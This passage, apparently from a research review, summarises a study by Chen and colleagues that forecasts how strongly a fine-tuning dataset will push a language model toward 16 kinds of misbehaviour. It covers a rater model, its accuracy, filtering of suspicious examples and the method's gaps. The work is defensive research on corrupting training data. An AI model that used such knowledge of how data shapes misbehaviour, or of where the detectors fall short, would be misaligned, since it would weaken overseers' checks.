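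Their best forecaster uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly it encourages the misbehavior in question. The highest such rating across all 16 kinds of misbehavior is used to measure how broadly the data might corrupt the model. A simple statistical model combines these two ratings with how common the misbehavior is after fine-tuning in general and how often the target model already shows it. The forecaster had an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and on stronger models than any used to build it. Language models that made the forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

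This is a harder test than Paul's, whose classifier was trained on adapters closely related to the ones it had to identify. But Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behavior in conversation. When they used the forecaster's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

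The forecaster predicts how one dataset will affect many dispositions, so it covers side effects that a comparison of two updates would miss. It doesn't predict how two trained dispositions will interact. Some datasets mix examples of misbehavior with ordinary training data, but no question compares a model trained on two harmful datasets with models trained on each separately.
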